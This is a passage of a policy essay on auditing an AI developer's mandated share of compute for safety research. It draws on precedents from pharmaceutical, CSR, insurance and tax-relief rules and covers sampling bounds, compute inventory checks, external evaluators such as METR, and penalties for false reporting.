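For about a decade, the pledge seemed to work. The industry's interim target was 8 percent by 1991, and members had already reached 9.2 percent in 1990 (Government of Canada, 1991). The government expected them to meet the final target too, and they did. The ratio then fell below 10 percent in 2001 and has stayed there. Lee and colleagues estimated the members' total shortfall from 2010 to 2020 at more than 7 billion Canadian dollars. By then the government had little left to withhold, because trade agreements had committed Canada to stronger patents. Thirty-seven years of careful public measurement didn't stop the decline, since companies with low ratios faced no consequences.

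Another problem was that an association made the promise for its members. In 2024, 46 of the 101 companies for which the board could calculate a ratio reported no research spending. A contract with one developer avoids this problem because the developer itself makes the promise.

The industry's main defence is that the definition is out of date. The industry association, now called Innovative Medicines Canada, says in *Canada's R&D Pharmaceutical Sector* that the 1987 rules leave out partnerships with hospitals and universities and investments in biotechnology start-ups. The complaint about start-ups is fair, but the one about partnerships is only partly right, because the board's figures for 2024 include 154.6 million dollars of research done at universities and hospitals.

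Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Research and Development Pharmaceutical Sector, 2023* (2026) uses a broader international definition. The association commissioned the study, but the agency carried it out independently. The agency found that the sector spent 2.7 to 3.5 billion dollars on research in 2023 and had revenue of 40.1 billion. It gives a range because when one company pays another to do research, both may report the same spending.

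| Measure | Year | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, 1987 definition | 2023 | 3.7% |
| Statistics Canada, in-house research only | 2023 | 5.0% |
| Statistics Canada, in-house and outsourced | 2023 | 6.7–8.7% |
| Industry association, from Statistics Canada data | 2019 | 9.7% |

These measures cover somewhat different companies and revenues, so they aren't strictly comparable, but even the broadest falls just short of 10 percent. Innovative Medicines Canada based its 9.7 percent on research spending of 2.2 billion dollars. Lee and colleagues object that the 2.2 billion figure is the top of a range and includes companies outside the association, whose members spent between 0.9 and 1.4 billion. An earlier reply from the Government of Canada, *Pharmaceutical research and development (R&D) investment and number of clinical trials*, put the members' ratio at 5.8 percent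 under a broader definition.

The companies have a better argument about the terms of the deal. Bill Dempster, in a comment on the article by Lee and colleagues, quotes the 1993 letter as assuming that the business and regulatory environment would not "undergo substantial change". Dempster adds that rebates to insurers have since cut effective prices by around 35 percent. If the regulator's sales figures include the money companies later paid back, the true ratio for 2024 would be about 6.3 percent. That is still well short of the pledge, but a company could reasonably argue that the base had changed.

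A safety share will run into the same dispute much sooner, because AI research changes faster than drug research. When the definition changes, the company should report its share under both the old and the new wording for at least a year. The contract should also list the events that excuse a shortfall, because a general assumption that conditions won't change much gives the company an excuse in any year it needs one.

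### India's 2 percent rule

Under India's Companies Act of 2013, larger companies were to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covered a broad list of causes including education, health, the environment and the arts. The rule applied to any company with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net worth of at least 5 billion. Dharmapala and Khanna explain in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2016) that a committee of each company's board had to set a CSR policy and monitor it. A company that spent less than 2 percent had to explain why, and faced a penalty only if it gave no acceptable explanation.

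The company and each officer at fault faced a fine of 10,000 rupees, plus 1,000 for each further day. Over a full year, each fine would total 374,000 rupees, or less than $6,000 at the exchange rate of the time. A company with an average profit of 5 billion rupees had to spend 100 million a year, so its own fine would have been under 0.4 percent of what it saved by not complying. Two years after the law took effect, 37 of the 100 largest companies were still spending less than the required 2 percent, according to an auditor's count cited by Columbia Business School. India has since tightened the rule by requiring companies to transfer unspent money to approved funds or accounts.

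More surprisingly, companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut their spending towards 2 percent after the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found this among the 100 largest companies, which the stock market regulator had required to disclose their social spending the year before the law. The researchers' tests suggest that the cuts were not just unusually high figures falling back by chance. Companies that had spent less than 2 percent increased their spending, by enough that the group's total still rose.

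Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that companies which had spent voluntarily cut back after the law. Columbia Business School's summary of their research, *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), puts the cut at 33 percent, but the school reported 67 percent from an earlier version of the work, so the size is uncertain. According to the summary, the law also reduced total spending, which conflicts with what Dharmapala and Khanna found for the 100 largest companies. The two studies cover different companies and years, so the effect on total spending remains in doubt, but high spenders cut back in both.

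Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that customers had been able to learn something about a company from its voluntary spending, but could not do so once the spending was compulsory. The former high spenders increased their advertising, perhaps to make up for the lost signal. Voluntary safety research probably benefits some AI developers in a similar way, by helping them recruit researchers and win cautious customers. If every developer had to spend at least 5 percent, one that had been spending 8 percent might see less reason to keep spending that much.

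A minimum share low enough for the weakest companies to meet could lead the strongest to cut back, which would do the most damage if those companies were also doing the best research. In a rescue, the rescuer can avoid this by setting the company's required share well above what it already devotes to safety research, using the same kind of baseline that rules against displacement need. A government that wants one minimum for the whole industry has a harder choice, because the same number has to apply to weak and strong companies.

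### Insurers' refunds and Britain's random checks

American health insurers face a minimum share with a much stronger penalty. Under the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, they must spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and quality improvement in policies for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent in policies for large employers. The ratio is

(medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

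and the test generally uses a three-year average. An insurer that falls short has to refund the difference to its customers. With $1 billion of premiums after taxes and a ratio of 77 percent, it would owe 3 percent, or $30 million. The formula fixes the amount in advance, so nobody has to negotiate over it.

Quality improvement is the part of the formula that insurers can inflate. To count, an activity must aim to improve patients' health in a way that the insurer can measure, such as helping people avoid a return to hospital. Marketing and most work to control costs don't count. But federal examiners found insurers counting part of their office space and even marketing as quality improvement, and in 2022 the government limited the category to costs directly related to quality improvement.

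A minimum ratio can also reward high costs. Under an 80% minimum, an insurer that pays $80 in claims can charge up to $100 in premiums and keep $20 for expenses and profit. If the same care costs $100, it can charge $125 and keep $25, so it has less reason to bargain with hospitals. A safety share based on R&D compute has a similar flaw, because running pointless safety experiments allows the company to do more capabilities research.

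The UK gives companies tax relief for research spending rather than requiring them to spend a minimum share on it, but this gives them a similar reason to stretch the definition of research. To count, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by resolving a real uncertainty. HMRC, the tax authority, opened enquiries into a random sample of claims for 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud made up 16.7 percent of the relief by value, or about £1.13 billion. This was several times its previous estimate. Unlike a random sample, checks that focus on suspicious claims can't show how many ordinary-looking claims are also wrong.

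HMRC's rate of error and fraud was about a quarter in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, and below 5 percent in the scheme that large companies mostly used. A frontier developer has professional accountants and is more like the large companies. But the relief for small companies was much more generous, and Chen and colleagues' model suggests that this alone would attract more bad claims. HMRC's figure combines honest mistakes with fraud. That is appropriate for a safety share too, because an experiment that doesn't qualify adds nothing to safety research, whatever the company's motives.

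### Warning signs for an auditor

Each case suggests a warning sign that an auditor could look for in an AI developer's records. These signs can all have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to investigate, not proof of a breach.

| Warning sign | Case | What to check at an AI developer | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results just above the requirement | China | Whether jobs changed category late in the quarter | The company planned its work to meet the target |
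| A matching fall in another category | China | Whether the "new" safety jobs use the same code, data and staff as the old ones | The company really moved machines to safety research |
| A high spender falling to the minimum | India | The share before and after the agreement, under one definition | A large safety project ended |
| A new definition that raises the figure | Canada | The share under both definitions | The old wording misses a new kind of research |
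| Growth in loosely defined costs | US insurers | Whether staff and experiments grew along with the costs | The safety team needed more support |
| Many errors in a random sample | UK | Whether the errors mostly favour the company | The definition is unclear |

A matching fall in another category needs the most care to interpret. In China, a drop in office costs was suspicious because doing more research doesn't normally reduce a company's travel bills. At a developer with a fixed stock of chips, safety research can grow only if something else shrinks, so an honest company will show a matching fall too. Suppose safety research rises from 4 to 10 units of compute while work on training with human feedback falls from 20 to 14. An auditor can't tell from these totals whether the work changed or was only relabelled, but can find out from the job log. If the 6 units are still used to run last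 quarter's training scripts for the same team, only the label has changed. A company could rename the scripts, so the auditor should compare their contents.

Bunching is also harder to interpret with a single company. Chen and colleagues could see it because they plotted thousands of companies, while a rescuer has one result per quarter. If a developer with a 20 percent requirement reports between 20.0 and 20.3 percent for eight quarters in a row, it is clearly adjusting its share to meet the target. The contract allows this, but the auditor should find out how the developer does it. Starting another qualifying experiment in the last two weeks of a quarter is legitimate, even if it isn't always good research. Reclassifying a finished training run in those weeks is much more suspicious.

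To detect a fall towards the required minimum, auditors need records from well before the agreement, and they should apply the contract's definition to those records. They shouldn't rely on the company's own earlier figures, which may have included misuse filters or other work that the contract excludes.

### Where the comparison is weak

None of the percentages from these cases predicts what an AI developer would do. The Chinese estimate of 24.2 percent depends on how easily companies could pass off office costs as research and how often the authorities checked. Relabelling could be worse at an AI developer, because so much of its work serves both safety and capabilities, or milder, because auditors would be watching one company closely. Chen and colleagues argue that concentrating checks on fewer companies makes relabelling more costly, which favours a rescuer with a single contract.

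Outsiders also hold better evidence in the other industries than they do in AI. Health insurers pay claims to doctors and hospitals, which keep their own records and complain if the money doesn't arrive. A drug trial involves hospitals, patients and a medical regulator. An AI safety experiment may run entirely inside the developer's data centre, with no outsider to notice if it never took place.

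The rules in China and the UK reward companies that choose to take part, while a rescued developer would have to meet the requirement. The Chinese companies that joined the programme tended to be more productive and to have better research opportunities than those that stayed out. A rescued developer might not have good safety projects ready or enough researchers to run them, and companies in that position did the most relabelling of other spending as research.

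Rules written for slow-growing industries don't suit AI. India and the US use three-year averages to smooth out unusual years, which works well when profits or premiums change by a few percent a year. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, the average of the previous three years is only about 11 percent of the current year's total, so it would be an even worse base for the required share than last year's compute alone.

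## Auditing the reported share and ruling on compliance

The warning signs from other industries help an auditor decide where to look first, but ruling on compliance requires checking the whole reported share. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides that check into two parts: making sure that the compute auditors can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. An auditor should look for missing compute before sampling the log, because a sample can't include a job the company never logged. After testing how the company classified its jobs, the auditor recalculates the share.

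### Finding compute that is missing from the log

The auditor starts with records that the company didn't write. Financial auditors routinely ask a company's bank to confirm its balance instead of relying on the company's copy of the statement. A compute auditor can do the same with chip sellers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers, as long as the contract obliges the company to let them answer.

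Suppose a developer's log covers 100,000 chips, all of one type. Sellers confirm delivering 62,000 chips to the developer, and cloud providers confirm renting it another 43,000, for a total of 105,000. The developer shows the auditor that 2,000 chips have broken and 2,000 are still in crates. That leaves 101,000 working chips, 1,000 more than the log covers.

Electricity use gives a rougher check on the number of chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, then 100,000 chips can't draw more than 140 megawatts. A meter reading of 180 megawatts would suggest about 29,000 extra chips. But the estimate for each chip could easily be wrong by 5 percent, or 5,000 chips in total, so a meter reading can't show whether 1,000 are missing. The check also works only if the developer's machines have their own meter, which they may not in a building with several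 tenants.

The supplier records have gaps too. A subsidiary may have bought some of the chips, and a cloud invoice may show the amount charged but not the number of chips or hours. So the auditor should also search the company's payments for suppliers that might be providing compute billed as something else, such as AI-generated training data.

The simplest way to treat unexplained chips is to add them to the base as if they had done no safety research. If the missing compute is a fraction h of the reported base, a reported share s becomes

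s / (1 + h)

If a company reports a 20 percent safety share, the real share is 19.8 percent if h is 1 percent, and 19.0 percent if h is 5 percent. To report 20 percent when the real share is 15 percent, the company would have to hide a third as much compute as it reports, which would be hard to conceal from its suppliers. A cap on capabilities research is much more sensitive to hidden compute. If a company reports 15 units of capabilities research out of 100 and runs another 5 in secret, its real capabilities research is a third larger than it reports.

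### Sampling the safety projects

The auditor next tests whether the work the company labelled as safety research qualifies. Because the requirement is a minimum, the company has no reason to hide safety research under other labels, so the auditor can concentrate on the jobs the company claimed.

An auditor can draw projects at random in proportion to their compute, as in Larsen and Dean's disclosures, but examine each project's code, data and plans. Weighting by compute matters because projects differ in size. If a company has 200 safety projects and one of them uses 30 percent of the safety compute, a sample of 30 that gives every project an equal chance will miss that project 85 percent of the time. A weighted sample will almost certainly include it. Financial auditors test payments the same way and call it monetary unit sampling.

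Suppose a fraction p of the claimed safety compute doesn't qualify. One draw lands on qualifying work with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 draws, p is 9.5 percent, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at least 90.5 percent of the claimed compute qualifies. If the company reported a safety share of 20 percent, its real share is at least 20 × 0.905, or 18.1 percent.

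| Draws, all clean | Upper bound on misclassified safety compute | Lower bound on a reported 20% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 14.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 19.8% |

Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives a good approximation. Larger samples soon add little. Going from 30 draws to 59 raises the lower bound by 0.9 percentage points, while the next 240 draws raise it by only 0.8.

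The method also works when the auditor finds errors. If one of 30 projects doesn't qualify, the upper bound on p is the value at which the auditor would find at most one error only 5 percent of the time. That value is 14.9 percent, so the lower bound on the share falls to 17.0 percent. With two errors, the upper bound on p is 19.5 percent and the lower bound on the share is 16.1 percent.

An auditor can do better by reviewing all of the largest projects and sampling the rest. Suppose ten projects use 60 percent of the safety compute and all of them qualify. Thirty clean draws from the other projects limit misclassification to 9.5 percent of the remaining 40 percent, or 3.8 percent of all safety compute. The lower bound is then 19.2 percent after 40 reviews, slightly higher than the bound from 59 weighted draws from the whole list.

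### What the calculation assumes

The calculation's main assumption is that the auditor judges every project correctly. If the auditor recognises only a fraction d of the projects that don't qualify, the upper bound on misclassification becomes 9.5 percent divided by d. An auditor who recognises 80 percent of them can rule out misclassification above 11.9 percent, which puts the lower bound on the share at 17.6 percent. An auditor who recognises half can only rule out misclassification above 19 percent, which reduces the lower bound to 16.2 percent.

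Errors of judgement also tend to be biased in one direction. If the auditor wrongly believes that some kind of training on human feedback qualifies, every project of that kind will pass, and sampling a thousand projects won't reveal the mistake. To reduce this risk, the contract can require two reviewers to judge each project separately. It can also provide for measuring d by mixing in past projects that the expert panel has already ruled on, without telling the reviewers which they are. If the reviewers misjudge a quarter of those, better guidance will help more than a larger sample.

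The draws must also be random and outside the company's control. The company should freeze its log before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't tidy up the records of only the selected projects. Since a project can contain both qualifying and non-qualifying jobs, the auditor should draw individual GPU-hours and examine the job that used each one, along with the project that job belonged to.

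An auditor can draw a clean sample in one quarter by luck. If 5 percent of a company's claimed safety compute doesn't qualify, 30 draws will all be clean 21 percent of the time. If the same share fails to qualify every quarter for a year, the chance of four clean samples in a row is about 0.2 percent. Modest quarterly samples therefore expose a persistent problem, provided that the auditor can reopen earlier quarters after finding an error.

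### Checking the arithmetic and the base

The last test covers the whole log rather than a sample, because a computer can repeat the full calculation. The auditor applies the contract's conversion ratios to the frozen log, using separately written code, and compares the result with the company's. Mistakes at this stage are likely to be simple, such as a job the company counted twice or a new chip with the wrong ratio.

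The auditor should calculate the base from the confirmed inventory, not from the jobs in the log. This brings in idle machines and any chips that the first test added. Combining the results gives a cautious lower bound:

lowest share = s × (1 − p) / (1 + h)

With a reported share of 20 percent, 30 clean draws and 1 percent of compute unexplained, the true share could be as low as 17.9 percent. This bound is cautious because it assumes the worst plausible result on both tests at once.

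### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is an auditor's stated degree of confidence that a reported figure is free of material error, meaning an error large enough to affect a decision. Under limited assurance, the auditor mostly questions staff, compares totals and looks into anything odd, then reports whether anything came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the logging system and a sample of the underlying jobs, then gives an opinion on whether the figure is right in all material respects. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and accounting standards don't assign it a percentage.

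The contract should define how large an error counts as material. If an error of half a percentage point is material for a reported share of 20 percent, the auditor has to rule out misclassification above 2.5 percent of the safety compute. Sampling alone would take 119 clean draws, meaning draws with no misclassification. If ten large projects account for 60 percent of the safety compute and pass a full review, 47 clean draws from the rest are enough.

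Limited assurance is enough for early warnings during a quarter, and for the first quarter or two while the company is building its logging system. A finding that releases an instalment of the rescue money or triggers a penalty should be based on reasonable assurance.

### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset them. A rescuer can weaken that incentive by appointing the auditor and having the company pay a fixed fee through the trustee who holds the reserved money. Only the rescuer should be able to dismiss the auditor, and only for stated reasons. The rescuer also has a conflict of interest, because a government that has just saved a company may prefer to hear that the rescue is working. The auditor should therefore have the right to publish its opinion without anyone's permission.

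Anthropic has set a similar standard for outside evaluators of its models. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they need expertise in assessing frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Few organisations have this expertise without having worked closely with a developer. One solution is for an accounting firm to test the inventory and the arithmetic while technical reviewers judge the projects.

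Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so anyone considering such a firm as an auditor should ask how much of its income depends on the developer's products.

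### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No outside auditor appears to have verified a developer's safety share yet. The nearest precedent is at Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed whether AI is speeding up research. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the models, and puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly 140 working days. If reviewing a safety project takes two days, the same effort would cover about 70 projects, enough for a clean sample to bring the upper bound below 5 percent.

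*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed staffing data, employee surveys and results for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it received, which includes training compute in each domain. METR used the compute data to test whether faster growth in training compute accounted for Anthropic's faster progress, and became confident that it didn't. A developer can therefore give outsiders compute figures detailed enough to check a claim.

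The public saw much less. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

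Access was also limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. An auditor ruling on compliance needs a stronger position, so if the company declines to provide records for a sampled project, that project should count as not qualifying.

Brinsa also describes how the public and private versions of one estimate differed. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above 2, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup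 factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A developer required to devote 20 percent to safety could privately estimate its share at 19 to 21 percent but publish only "about 20 percent", hiding a possible shortfall. It should have to give the rescuer and the public the same figure and range. The contract also has to say whose interpretation prevails if the developer and the auditor read the same evidence differently.

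Outside reviewers can catch ordinary mistakes in a company's evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument in its February risk report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also found the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. An auditor of a safety share should likewise separate whether a claim seems true from whether the company's evidence establishes it. Even if the auditor suspects that a project qualifies, the company has to supply the evidence before the project's hours count.

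### Redactions and embedded evaluators

The terms of METR's reviews of AI companies changed during 2026. In a pilot in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. METR based that review only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

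Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides whether material falls within them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A right to publish is less useful when the company controls the evidence in this way. After giving up its veto, Anthropic redacted far more than it had from the October review, presumably because METR had seen far more sensitive material.

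A rescuer should receive the full, unredacted audit report. The public version could leave out project names, code and total GPU-hours, but it should always include the safety share, the number of projects sampled, the number that failed and the auditor's opinion. Anthropic names compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, though it published its own 6 percent figure for safety research. Rivals learn much less from a percentage than from the underlying hours. The contract should name someone other than the company to settle disputes about redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which shows how hard it can be to get such material without a prior agreement on access.

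Anthropic has begun embedding evaluators, giving the METR team equipment, office space and internal tools. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Embedded evaluators could check a safety project while it is running and talk to the people doing it, which would give better evidence than documents reviewed months later.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the resident examiners who work inside banks. Examiners who spend years in one bank can come to see things as its managers do, so regulators often rotate them. A rescuer should rotate its auditors too. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A rescuer negotiating before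 any standards exist would have to write its own.

### What cloud providers and chips can confirm

Evidence from outside the company can show how much compute it used much more reliably than what the compute was for. A cloud provider knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, and may be able to use network traffic to tell large training runs from the routine running of models for customers. But training a model to study deception can look the same to the provider as training a model to sell. The provider may also own shares in the developer, so its confirmation isn't always independent.

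Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider developers that split or alter their workloads to avoid regulation. They derive a possible way to detect this using information that cloud providers could realistically observe. Splitting matters most for rules that apply only above a certain size. It doesn't change a developer's safety share if every account is in the inventory, so the provider's most useful contribution here is a complete list of the developer's accounts.

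The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both the amount and the allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. That is reasonable for broad categories such as training and serving customers, but more optimistic for distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a method that provides raw evidence of what a cluster of chips did. The paper leaves open whether the declared work complies with any rule and does not try to address undeclared chips.

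*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes another approach, which would protect company secrets. Devices on the network would record evidence of what ran on the chips. The company would keep the records and give the verifier only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the records. If anyone changed a record, its hash would no longer match. The verifier would later pick a random subset of the records, and the company would enter them into a secure system that both sides trust. That system would check the records and release only an answer in an agreed format.

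*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical tools for verifying an international treaty aren't ready to use. A rescuer's auditor has an easier job than a treaty inspector, because the company has agreed to let the auditor inspect its machines and question its staff. The auditor can also borrow the hashing idea, using ordinary software. If the company sends the auditor a hash of its job log every night, it can't rewrite October's entries in January without the auditor noticing. The company could still label a job falsely when it first logs it, so the hash doesn't show that the log is accurate.

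| Evidence | What it can confirm today | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' delivery records | How many chips the company received | Where they are and who uses them |
| Cloud providers' records | Chips rented, hours and accounts | The purpose of the work |
| Electricity meters | Roughly how many chips are running | Small omissions, and what the chips are doing |
| Nightly hashes of the log | That nobody changed the log later | Whether the entries were true |
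| Code, data and interviews | What a sampled project was for | Projects outside the sample |

### The 6 percent error in Larsen and Dean's proposal

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They think auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 percent despite those incentives. They don't specify in their summary what the 6 percent is a percentage of. It is probably all compute, because their plan caps capabilities research as a share of all compute and the error that matters to them is capabilities work that escapes the cap. It could also be whichever category the auditor is checking.

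| Reported safety share | If the error is 6% of all compute | If the error is 6% of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0–10% | 3.8–4.2% |
| 11% | 5–17% | 10.3–11.7% |
| 20% | 14–26% | 18.8–21.2% |

The first two rows use the figures for non-capabilities research in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosures. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it exceeds all such research in their first example. An auditor could then approve a reported 4 percent at a company that did no safety research. Anthropic's July estimate, which comes to about 4 percent of all compute, would be just as hard to verify. Even if a company reported 20 percent, the true share might be 14 percent.

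The low ends are worst cases, because they assume all the misreported work is in the safety category. A company could also disguise capabilities research as customer service or idle time, which would weaken a cap on that research but leave safety's share of all compute unchanged. Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, so a rescuer shouldn't simply write their 6 percent into a contract as the margin for error.

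Sampling can reach the accuracy described in the second reading. The auditor needs 49 clean draws to limit misclassification to 6 percent of the safety compute, if the log is complete and the auditor judges the projects correctly. The rescuer should require the auditor to state the error both in percentage points of the base and as a fraction of the safety compute. If the safety share is very small, the auditor should review every sizeable safety project, since there will be fewer of them and the company has less room for error.

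### A decision rule with a margin for error

A ruling can use both the auditor's best estimate of the safety share and its lower bound:

- If the lower bound meets the requirement, the company has complied.
- If the best estimate is below the requirement, the company has a shortfall.
- If the best estimate meets the requirement but the lower bound doesn't, the result is unsettled and the auditor draws a second sample.

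The table applies this rule to a requirement of 18 percent. In each case the auditor has drawn 30 projects and found no missing compute.

| Reported share | Projects that don't qualify | Best estimate | Lower bound | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20.0% | 18.1% | Complied |
| 19% | 0 | 19.0% | 17.2% | Unsettled |
| 20% | 1 | 19.3% | 17.0% | Unsettled |
| 20% | 4 | 17.3% | 14.4% | Shortfall |

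The company in the second row would pass after 26 more clean draws, and the one in the third row after 16. The contract should fix the size of the second sample in advance and set a slightly stricter bound for both samples together, because an auditor who kept drawing until the company passed would eventually pass one that had fallen short.

This rule makes the developer bear the uncertainty. An honest developer has to deliver a little more than 18 percent or pay for a larger sample, which seems fair because the developer controls the quality of its own records. If the auditor had to prove a breach instead, a developer with poor records could do less research than it owed without being found in breach. But an inconclusive result shouldn't lead to a penalty, since the developer may have done everything the contract required.

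The shortfall of 0.7 points in the last row is about 4 percent of the requirement. This is within the 10 percent carry-over limit, so the company would make up the hours in the next quarter. A shortfall above the limit would lead to the payment in the contract. Since four errors in 30 draws give only a rough estimate, the company should be able to ask for a full review at its own expense before it pays.

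Deadlines keep the process from running past the next instalment of rescue money. The company could have 15 days after the quarter ends to freeze its log and report, and the auditor another 45 to test the figure. The company would then have 15 days to correct mistakes or produce missing evidence, and the ruling would follow within 15 more, at most 90 days after the quarter ends. The auditor should be able to inspect any corrections, and the company shouldn't be able to replace projects that failed the audit with new ones.

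The auditor should find the facts, and an adjudicator named in the contract should decide whether they show a breach, because a rescuer with money at stake may not want to declare one. The rescuer could keep the power to waive a penalty, but it should have to publish the waiver with its reasons. Otherwise, it could quietly abandon the safety share as soon as enforcing it became inconvenient.

### Honest errors and false reports

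An honest error calls for a corrected figure and more hours of safety research. A false report needs a separate penalty, even if the developer met the required share. If a developer meets the requirement by devoting 20 percent to safety research but forges one project's records to report 22 percent, the rescuer still gets all the research the contract required, but it can no longer rely on the developer's records.

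Most of the errors can favour the company without any dishonesty, because capabilities research is usually so much larger than safety research that even an unbiased classifier will produce this pattern. In the earlier example, where the classifier mislabels 2 percent of each category, about 94 percent of the mislabelled compute favours the company.

Better evidence of intent comes from what people knew when they filed the report. Auditors might find conflicting descriptions of a project in the budget and the safety report, or signs that someone changed a label after the auditor drew the sample or told staff not to mention a cluster. Deciding whether someone lied is a different job from counting GPU-hours, so auditors should pass these signs to investigators who can take sworn statements.

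Larsen and Dean want companies to state explicitly that they aren't using outside compute to get around the limits or misclassifying capabilities work, since both can happen without anyone setting out to deceive. A rescue contract can require the chief executive to sign such a statement each quarter, after asking the heads of research and infrastructure to sign one for their own teams. An executive who signs without checking can then be at fault even if they didn't know the figure was wrong. The signatures won't expose a conspiracy the leaders don't know about, so employees also need a protected way to contact the auditor.

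The penalty for false reporting should not depend on the number of missing hours, or a company could treat it as part of the price of compute. The rescuer could withhold the next instalment, demand early repayment of a loan, or require the company to remove the executives responsible. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, so a false report to a federal rescuer could expose individuals to prosecution. A company that finds an error and reports it before the auditor does should face only the ordinary correction, since a harsher response would give it a reason to hide the error.
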